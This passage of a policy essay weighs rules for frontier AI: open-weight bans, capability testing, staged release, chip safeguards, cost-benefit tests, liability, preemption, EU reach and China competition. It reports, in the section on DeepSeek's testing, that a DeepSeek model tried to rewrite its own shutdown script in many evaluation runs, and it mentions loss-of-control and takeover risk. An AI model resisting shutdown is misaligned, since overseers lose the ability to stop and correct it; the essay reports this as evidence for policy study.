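Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, argues against acting now because he thinks people hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly after the first one. If criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects governments to respond long before the internet collapses. He also expects some warning before the worst biological attacks, because most bioterrorists are incompetent and AI will make their attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He would therefore save political effort for the danger of a superintelligent AI taking over, which might come without warning. He also thinks supporters of open weights deserve the chance to prove him wrong, because a world in which people own their AI might be much freer.

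He acknowledges a serious counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a very large attack might become possible before any small one happens.

A government that bans open weights after the first disaster cannot recall the model that caused it. This may be tolerable for cyberattacks, because defenders can fix the flaws that an old model can find, making the model less dangerous over time. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would stay dangerous until the world had a defense, which Amodei estimates could take years. Waiting for a disaster before banning open weights is therefore more reasonable for hacking than for biology, and a rule that treats both risks the same way will probably be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

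### Which rules could work?

Proposals range from outlawing publishing model weights, as the Gladstone report suggested in 2024, to rewarding it. Many would not affect Chinese models that people have already downloaded. The investment firm a16z, which also signed the letter, says the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026. The table assumes that the United States adopts each rule.

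| Rule | Effect on new open models | Effect on Chinese models already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Stops American releases | None |
| Ban on using Chinese models | Reduces American demand | Law-abiding users would stop, but the copies would remain |
| Duties on companies that host models | Makes hosts check models and users | Covers hosted copies, but not private ones |
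| Capability testing | Keeps dangerous American models private | None, unless hosts or users also need approval |
| Staged release | Delays publication | None |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Encourages American releases | None directly, though some users might switch |
| Hardware safeguards | Could stop unapproved models from running on new chips | Could block them on chips with the safeguards |

#### Bans and duties on hosts

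A ban on publishing weights is easy to understand and would work against developers within the country's jurisdiction. However, the leading open models are Chinese, so an American ban would mostly remove their American competitors. It could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

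The US government has considered acting against the Chinese models. Lawfare reported on a proposal to make companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban or put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Narrower measures included bans on government purchases, which make sense for sensitive government work but do not affect criminals' use of the models.

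Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would put more responsibility on the companies that give people access to models, since they are often in the best position to prevent misuse. A cloud company can watch for attacks no matter who trained the model, so this is one of the few proposals that would cover Chinese models already in circulation. It would not cover someone who runs a model at home, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

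#### Capability testing

Testing is more precise than a ban because it would let harmless open models through. But the Trump administration's secret framework seems to exempt open-weight models made by American companies, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says this doesn't mean they should be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can reverse a mistake about an open model, but it may do little harm while American open models remain behind the frontier.

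The most detailed system of this kind comes from DeepSeek, a company that would be hard to regulate under American law. On December 3, it published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a service and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it will test the model without the extra safeguards that run on its servers, because those safeguards do not come with the weights. In a November evaluation by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

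DeepSeek then compares the new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after the ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the closed frontier. It needs further risk analysis, safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
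- **L3:** The model equals or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek may publish it only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety, and the committee must approve.

This procedure applies the idea of marginal risk and shares its weakness. If a competitor publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, so two companies could keep lowering the standard for each other. The tests at every level limit this problem if DeepSeek applies them strictly. Liu notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, with outside experts invited when necessary.

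#### Staged release

Under staged release, a developer gives a model to selected defenders before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 after training improved the model's hacking skills faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let chosen security partners use the model.

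Two weeks is shorter than the month in which Mozilla fixed its 423 bugs, and many organizations need far longer to install an update. But outsiders can easily check a fixed delay, and a longer one would do little to users beyond making them wait. The delay could also depend on progress, for example by lasting until the makers of major operating systems and browsers have fixed the serious flaws that the model found.

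Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a developer widens access only as it gathers credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Their proposal differs from the July letter mainly in requiring developers to show that publication is safe, whereas the letter's signatories want no restrictions until harm has been demonstrated. Because nobody can undo a release, the stricter approach makes more sense for the few models near the frontier than for the thousands of smaller ones, where it would be a large burden with little benefit.

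#### A safe harbor for companies that publish

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more American open models. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes granting them that protection if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

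This plan is appealing because it connects openness to testing and gives users an alternative to Chinese models. It could also partly answer the complaint that closed developers want special treatment. A company could presumably meet the schedule with models somewhat behind its best, which would keep the marginal risk low if similar open models already existed. But the plan is voluntary, so a company that valued its secrets more than the legal protection could decline, as could a reckless one that wanted to publish without an evaluation.

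#### Hardware safeguards

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. Chips are an obvious candidate because every model runs on them. A chip could keep a signed record of the software it runs, or block large models that lack approval. In principle, a rule on chips is the only one in the table that could stop a private copy of a Chinese model from running.

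Safeguards built into chips would take years to put in place, since the chips in use today lack them and owners could keep using those chips. China could also make chips without the safeguards. Stricter versions would make open weights less valuable, because an organization could no longer be sure that it can run its own model without permission. A narrower version that applied only to very large clusters would not affect most private users, but it would also miss a small group of attackers with a few ordinary machines.

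## What would strict controls cost, and how are the costs weighed against the risks?

Even a control that works as intended has drawbacks. Developers pay for compliance and earn revenue later if a model is delayed, patients and other users wait longer for the model's benefits, and competition weakens if some firms can't afford to comply. In his June essay, Amodei conceded that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to judge such tradeoffs. Nobody has a good estimate of the total cost for frontier AI, but rough estimates of the individual costs are enough to distinguish controls that a small gain in safety would justify from those that need a large one.

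### Compliance and competition

Compliance is probably the smallest cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars producing frontier systems. If ten firms each spent $10 million a year on tests, reports and auditors, as in the invented example used earlier, the total would be $100 million. By July, Anthropic alone was taking in more than that every day. Its annual run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, had passed $65 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

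The total cost would rise if the rules covered more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers may try to keep their models just under a compute threshold. Regulators might then investigate how companies train their models, which would cost both sides money without making anyone safer. They argue that rules on the uses of AI can be even more burdensome, because the compliance costs deter other businesses from adopting it.

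The $500 million revenue test in Anthropic's proposal would spare most startups. But WIRED pointed out that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, so a few startups could arguably meet the test.

A delay might hurt those startups more than the paperwork. If a company has enough cash for one year, a 60-day hold on its only product uses up about a sixth of the time it has to start earning money. Anthropic, which had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), could easily survive the same hold. A rule that delays releases can therefore weaken competition even if complying with it costs almost nothing.

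Rules that remove open models would affect prices more directly, because the cheapest open models cost a small fraction of what leading closed ones do. Customers forced to switch would lose less than the price gap suggests, because they would usually get a better model, though many don't need one.

### What the June withdrawal cost Anthropic

The 19 days when nobody could use Fable are the closest thing to a measurement of what a strict control costs a developer. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's predictions from before and after the government's order. Its central forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. Its low-end forecast for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted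 the order. The estimated chance of Anthropic going public before late May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 percent, but the company priced its shares in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

These are forecasts of the damage, and Anthropic's published run rates are too coarse to isolate the effect of a 19-day withdrawal. They do allow an upper limit to be calculated, since at the July rate of $65 billion a year, the whole company's revenue over 19 days was about $3.4 billion. The loss was probably a small part of that, because the order left Anthropic's other models on sale, including those behind Claude Code, its fastest-growing product. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, but Fable was back on sale for that entire quarter, so the withdrawal explains the slowdown only partly, if at all.

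The uncertainty may have done more harm than the lost sales. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that improvised regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and he expected the same conflict to recur within weeks. If he is right, published criteria would make strict controls less harmful without weakening them.

Anthropic's share prospectus describes regulatory risk at length but does not estimate its cost. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the company told investors new rules could limit the deployment of its models and shrink its market, and that strict Western regulation could help competitors in places with fewer rules. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to lose.

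Anthropic's business plan is better evidence of what strict controls would cost. Mowshowitz reads the plan as using AI to improve AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore restrict the center of the plan, whereas the June order affected two products. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That gives them legal room to accept such a limit, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

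An industry-wide delay would also cost each company less than a delay it faced alone. If only one developer has to hold back a model for 60 days, its customers can move to a competitor and may never return, whereas if every developer waits, most of the revenue arrives 60 days later. The companies still have to pay for their chips in the meantime, although they can use them to serve existing customers.

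### Growth and medicine that arrive later

The largest economic cost might fall on everyone else. In 2023, McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation could add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth until 2040, a range that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use to set up an economic model. Suppose the true figure is 1.8 points and a control delays the whole effect by four months, roughly what forecasters expect a 60-day waiting period to add before superintelligence. The US economy produces about $29 trillion a year, so the annual loss would be:

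1.8% × ⅓ of a year × $29 trillion ≈ $0.17 trillion

The loss would recur each year because the economy would stay four months behind where it would otherwise have been. Over ten years it comes to about $1.7 trillion, or between $0.6 trillion and $3.5 trillion across McKinsey's range. This estimate is almost certainly too high for a waiting period, which would delay only the next generation of models. Companies could keep selling their current models, and other businesses could keep learning to use them.

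The effect on medicine is harder to estimate. Amodei expects biomedicine to bring AI's biggest humanitarian benefits, but a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. If that time doesn't depend on how many other drugs are waiting, a four-month delay in discovering a drug means patients get it four months later. If AI produces so many candidates that they overwhelm regulators, as Amodei fears, some drugs would have spent those months in a queue anyway, so the delay would affect patients less. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. Shortening the pipeline by even one year would more than offset a four-month delay, so a government could slow frontier AI and still get medicines to patients sooner.

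### The break-even test

To compare these costs with a catastrophe, economists put a value on the lives at risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies use about $10 million per life when they set safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

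A control is worthwhile if:

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss > cost of the control

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million each, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion. If a control costs $1 trillion, about 3.5 percent of a year's GDP, it breaks even at:

$1 trillion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.03 percentage points

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Lowering the risk from 5 percent to 4.97 percent would be enough to justify the spending, counting only Americans alive today. They think a democratic government shouldn't rely on the value of all future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people living now.

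The control would fail the test if it lowered the risk by just 0.01 percentage points, because that reduction would be worth $340 billion, a third of the cost. A control that drove development to less careful companies could even raise the risk, and would then fail the test whatever it cost.

A control that only postponed a catastrophe would still have value. Jones (2023) values a year of life at around $250,000 in *The A.I. Dilemma*. At that rate, four more months of life for 340 million people would be worth about $28 trillion, so postponing a 5 percent risk of catastrophe by four months would be worth about $1.4 trillion.

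Delay can also lead to deaths. If 1 percent of Americans die each year (Jones's round figure) and AI medicine would halve that rate, it would save 1.7 million people a year. A four-month delay would then lead to about 570,000 deaths, a loss of $5.7 trillion at $10 million per life. To justify that loss plus the original $1 trillion, the control would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, about seven times as much as before. If AI medicine prevented only 5 percent of deaths, the control would have to lower the risk by about 0.05 points. Both figures probably overstate the cost of delay, since many of the people whom new medicine saves are old, while the $10 million is for someone with about 40 years left.

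The table adds a smaller catastrophe, a pandemic that kills a million people.

| Cost of the control | Loss it might prevent | Required fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Death of all Americans, $3.4 quadrillion | 0.03 points |
| $1.6 trillion, including a delay to medicine that prevents 5 percent of deaths | Death of all Americans | 0.05 points |
| $6.7 trillion, including a delay to medicine that halves deaths | Death of all Americans | 0.2 points |
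| $1 trillion | Death of a million people, $10 trillion | 10 points |
| $100 million | Death of a million people | 0.001 points |

Someone who fears a terrible pandemic but does not believe AI will cause human extinction could therefore easily support $100 million a year of testing, but would need to think the $1 trillion control extraordinarily effective to support it. Unlike the case for cheap controls, the case for very expensive ones depends mostly on the risk of extinction.

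### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones's 2023 paper asks when society should use a technology that brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of extinction. Society should keep going until:

value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk

He measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption, and puts it at 6 in the United States today. With a 1 percent annual risk, the threshold for stopping is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life that highly. With a 2 percent risk, the threshold is 5, so society should stop immediately.

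How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, doubling anyone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich they already are. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If it is 2, each further doubling adds much less well-being, so society would stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

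In a second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, at the start. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting in return for 10 percent growth, and then in an extreme case where consumption becomes infinite.

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
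| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In Jones's model, at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly justifies a greater risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Better medicine justifies much more risk, because the lives it saves can be weighed directly against the lives lost to extinction. Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90 percent if AI also makes everyone live much longer.

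This is the best economic argument against long delays, but it compares using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk, since society could then gain the longer lives with less danger. A later paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension*, adds the option of pausing for safety work and finds that allowing for growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

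Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and that risk aversion is 1.5. Both assumptions would make AI more attractive in Jones's model, yet Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limits of 0.28 and 29 percent differ because of how each model values the future and what it assumes AI will do, not because of any measurement. A government therefore can't use this literature to determine what level of risk is safe.

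### How much should society spend on safety?

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed regardless and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The best share of GDP depends on the product of the size of the risk, the value of the lives at stake, and how much each extra dollar reduces the risk. In his baseline, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. He calculates that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

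These percentages look too high for Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove half of the avoidable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The draft appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which would make safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. With both in the same units, the baseline spending would not be worth its cost unless the risk were more than twice as large or the money more than twice as effective.

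Many AI researchers think the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His general argument still holds, since a control has to achieve little to break even when everyone's life is at stake. But the paper is weak support for spending any particular share of GDP. Growiec and Prettner also favor heavy spending, at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even for someone who puts the risk at only about 1 percent.

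### The case for adopting AI gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman model how quickly industries should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so the least dangerous industries should switch first and the others should follow later.

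In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half the industries that adopted the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because its harms grow along with its abilities, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. The opposite holds for industries where the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, and these should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

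In the model, a short waiting period has little benefit on its own. Under its formula for learning, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of disaster from 20 percent to about 8 percent, but 90 days would lower it only to 19.8 percent. Three months would help much more if researchers used them to test an AI model and fix the problems they found. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover the dangers mostly through use, they would learn less while the technology was held back.

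Their policy advice is more about how AI is used than how it is trained. Private firms adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they might cause. A government could tax each industry's use of AI according to the expected harm to everyone else, or let low-risk industries adopt it freely while making the most dangerous ones wait. This reasoning would support keeping a new model out of critical infrastructure for a time, but it is a weaker argument for limiting all frontier training.

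### What if nobody can estimate the probabilities?

The most important number in these calculations, the chance of AI destroying humanity, is a guess. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Amodei puts it at 10 to 25 percent, while other experts put it near zero. The break-even test requires knowing how much a particular rule would change that chance, which is even harder to estimate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that economists such as Jones assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and don't examine its incentives to help them.

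In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari accepted that the uncertainty is huge but argued against abandoning an important problem for lack of data. The break-even test still helps show what each side has to believe. Opponents of a $1 trillion control have to believe that it would lower the risk of extinction by less than about 1 in 3,400, or that its real cost is much higher. Supporters have to explain how it would lower the risk by at least that much, which is difficult if companies can evade it.

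Governments can also act without settling how likely the risks are. *Radical Optionality* argues that they should build the capacity to govern AI now, because acting too early risks bad rules and waiting too long may leave no chance to act. Expert staff, secure testing facilities and reporting requirements cost little compared with delaying AI development, and would let officials respond quickly to new evidence. But this capacity helps only if officials are willing to use it, and it can't undo a mistake such as publishing the weights of a model that helps people make a pathogen.

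### Liability instead of approval

Another reply is to let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Lyons prefers this to licensing. Only the developer has to estimate the probability of harm in advance, and it knows the model best and has its own money at stake. A company whose models harm no one pays almost nothing, and no official can hold up a product for political reasons. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, making firms pay for all the damage afterwards would correct their incentives just as well as a tax in advance would, provided they expected to pay.

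That condition fails for the largest disasters. FutureSearch's central forecast put Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion shortly after its listing. Selling the whole company at that price would cover compensation for about 110,000 deaths at $10 million each. The owners would pay nothing for any harm beyond that, so the threat of a lawsuit could not make them more careful about it. The problem is worse for small companies. One worth $200 million could compensate for only 20 deaths, and this inability to pay is part of why liability burdens startups less.

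Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge reckless developers more and might demand tests before covering them. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Governments could cover losses above a certain level, but taxpayers would then pay for the largest losses, which most need deterring. Liability makes sense for fraud, ordinary cyberattacks and other harms that a company could pay for, but it can only supplement preventive rules when the harm is a pandemic or a loss of control.

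### Rules triggered by measured capabilities

A government could also reduce the cost by delaying only the models that tests flag as dangerous. Suppose a test flags one new model in ten and catches half of the dangerous ones. Delaying those models would cost about a tenth as much as delaying every new model and keep half the benefit, which is about five times as much safety per dollar. Even a mediocre test can therefore be better value than a delay for everyone, though someone worried about extinction might reasonably want both.

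Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law can rely on dangerous capabilities alone, partly because these are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They also think regulation is most useful for gathering evidence before a danger is obvious, and a rule that waits for clear proof can't do that. Amodei's June proposal avoids part of this problem by using compute to decide which models need testing, so a developer with a harmless model would pay for the tests but wouldn't face a long delay.

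## Can one country's controls work if development continues elsewhere?

A control is worth imposing only if it lowers the risk. If developers can escape it by crossing a border, or if rivals elsewhere carry on as before, the control is just as burdensome but provides less safety. This problem already exists inside the United States, where states have passed AI laws that the federal government wants to override. It is harder to solve between the United States and its allies, and hardest with China.

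### State laws and preemption

A state can regulate AI companies far beyond its borders, because few would give up their Californian customers to avoid a Californian law. The Trump administration objects to states setting rules this way, and companies complain about the cost of following several sets of rules. CSIS finds that the state laws agree on the main duties but differ on definitions and scope, two issues that have often held up legislation.

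In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. President Trump issued an executive order that December. Because an order cannot repeal state laws, it created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act that month, Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026, and California now has a much stricter bill, SB 27. In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

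The most detailed response came on June 4 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, for comment before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. That wording would probably suspend much of SB 53 and block the waiting period in SB 27. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. They would also be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

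House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's involvement, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. The draft also competed with dozens of AI bills that members had introduced by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

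Bills unfinished when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects Amodei's proposals to face very different politics in Washington once Democrats control both houses. A broad ban on state laws will then be harder to pass, but Trump could veto a federal law that lacks one. If neither side compromises, the state laws will stay in force.

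OpenAI calls its route to a national rule "reverse federalism". States first pass closely matching laws, and Congress then builds a single standard on those laws and replaces them. California, New York and Illinois have largely completed the first step, but Congress has not created the national standard.

In June, Anthropic said a federal law should override state laws only if it matched or exceeded the standard Anthropic had proposed. Amodei's November principles go further and would mostly let states exceed the federal minimum. Because there is no federal law in place, neither company has had to show what it would accept in practice. Congress would be sensible to adopt Anthropic's condition, because freezing state laws before equally strong federal duties begin would leave companies with fewer obligations than they have now.

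### How far the EU's rules reach

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer has to test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the limit would be almost $2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which makes the Act a strict control as well as a disclosure law. These powers began only in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

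Most of the large American developers have cooperated. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, although Google and OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 a year earlier. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does so in some other way.

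Europe's influence over AI developers comes from their wish to sell to European customers. A test that a company runs for the European Commission can protect people everywhere, because developers usually sell the same model worldwide, but an order to withdraw a model would protect only Europeans. The EU AI Act can do little about a model that an American company trains and uses entirely within the United States.

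### What American restrictions mean for other countries

The Commerce Department's June letter about Fable and Mythos made no exception for allies. Foreign customers had to wait four days longer than selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. A longer gap could leave foreign companies easier to attack. A European bank runs much of the same software as an American one, so it has many of the same flaws, but during the gap it would be unable to use the best model to find them.

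Allied governments also worry about losing access to unreleased American models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before release, but the American framework is secret, and it is unclear whether developers may still share unreleased models with foreign governments. An ally without that access would have to trust American assessments, and the United States did not publish its assessment of Fable. Companies also restrict foreign access. Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that since September 2025 the company has refused service to any business with majority owners in China or other restricted regions, wherever it operates.

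Critics of such restrictions argue that they make poorer countries more dependent on others. A government that cannot afford to train a frontier model has to build its services on someone else's. If the US government decides who gets new models, that government may get them last and have little recourse. Its companies would also fall behind in learning to use them, which would make local alternatives harder to develop.

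Countries can partly get around such restrictions by using Chinese open-weight models, but running the largest ones takes advanced chips, and the United States restricts sales of many of them. The argument is strongest against long or permanent restrictions. A delay of a few weeks could help poorer countries if software companies used the time to fix security flaws, since these countries often have few specialists to deal with a wave of attacks.

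### Have developers moved to escape rules?

In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and two years later it signed the EU's code of practice. Companies gave similar warnings about California's SB 1047, which never took effect. The state's milder SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence that companies would stay under strict controls, because SB 53 is cheap to follow and a company would gain little by moving its offices.

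Products and computing move across borders much more easily than companies do. Meta kept some Llama models that can interpret images out of the EU, saying the rules there were unpredictable. Chinese developers who could not buy the best American chips rented them in other countries, until the Commerce Department restricted this in November. In both cases, companies avoided a rule without moving their headquarters, so a government that watches only for departing companies will miss most of the evasion.

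Leaving the United States to escape a limit on training would be much harder for an AI company than leaving California. The company would need a huge number of advanced chips in its new country, and the US government could block their export. It would also have to persuade its researchers to emigrate. No frontier developer appears to have tried to leave, but no government has yet imposed a limit that would give a developer a strong reason to.

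### Would American limits hand China the lead?

The usual argument about China is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China will catch up and may then build the most dangerous systems with less care. This argument does not depend on anyone relocating. Leavy (2026) made it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, four days after Amodei's September essay.

How much development elsewhere matters depends first on the size of the American lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Epoch AI estimates that open models, the best of which are Chinese, lag behind closed ones by four months in general ability and six to seven months in cybersecurity.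 These estimates compare released models, so the gap between the models that laboratories keep private could be larger or smaller.

A 60-day waiting period would delay American superintelligence by about 126 days, by the forecast described earlier. If China did not slow down at all, a six-month lead would shrink to:

183 − 126 = 57 days

Even a fairly modest limit would eliminate a four-month lead. The argument is therefore a serious objection to such a limit, provided that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress.

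AI development in other countries probably depends partly on American work, because Chinese companies learn from American models and sometimes train on their outputs. *America First* suggests that if American laboratories slowed their public releases together, foreign ones might slow down too, and the United States could keep its lead. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown. As a hypothetical example, if half of China's progress depended on American releases, a 126-day American delay would shorten the lead by about 63 days.

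But a waiting period would not slow releases, so a Chinese laboratory that got around the access restrictions could use a new model for AI research before the company that made it could. That is a good reason to combine a waiting period with tighter controls on who can use new models.

#### Chips

Export controls are supposed to protect American companies' lead while they slow down. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power, partly because of these controls. Chhabra calls access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The computing advantage may matter more as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more AI systems to do it.

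American policy has been too inconsistent to test clearly whether one country's controls can work. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a reversal of the controls, a move that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called "a strategic misstep". The administration later tightened the controls in November 2026. Sebastian Mallaby and Chris McGuire discuss the limits of such measures in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

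Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite years of export controls, so the controls have clearly not produced a long lead. They may still have kept China from catching up, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The most prominent figures on each side of the debate have money at stake. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to sell chips to China, while Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the developers who would buy them.

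#### China's own rules

China regulates its AI companies. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities to offer the public generative AI services that can influence opinion. In practice, this works much like a license for public services and is stricter than anything in American law. But the rules give great weight to political content and exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the public, so they would do little to stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model for its own use.

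#### What is a lead worth?

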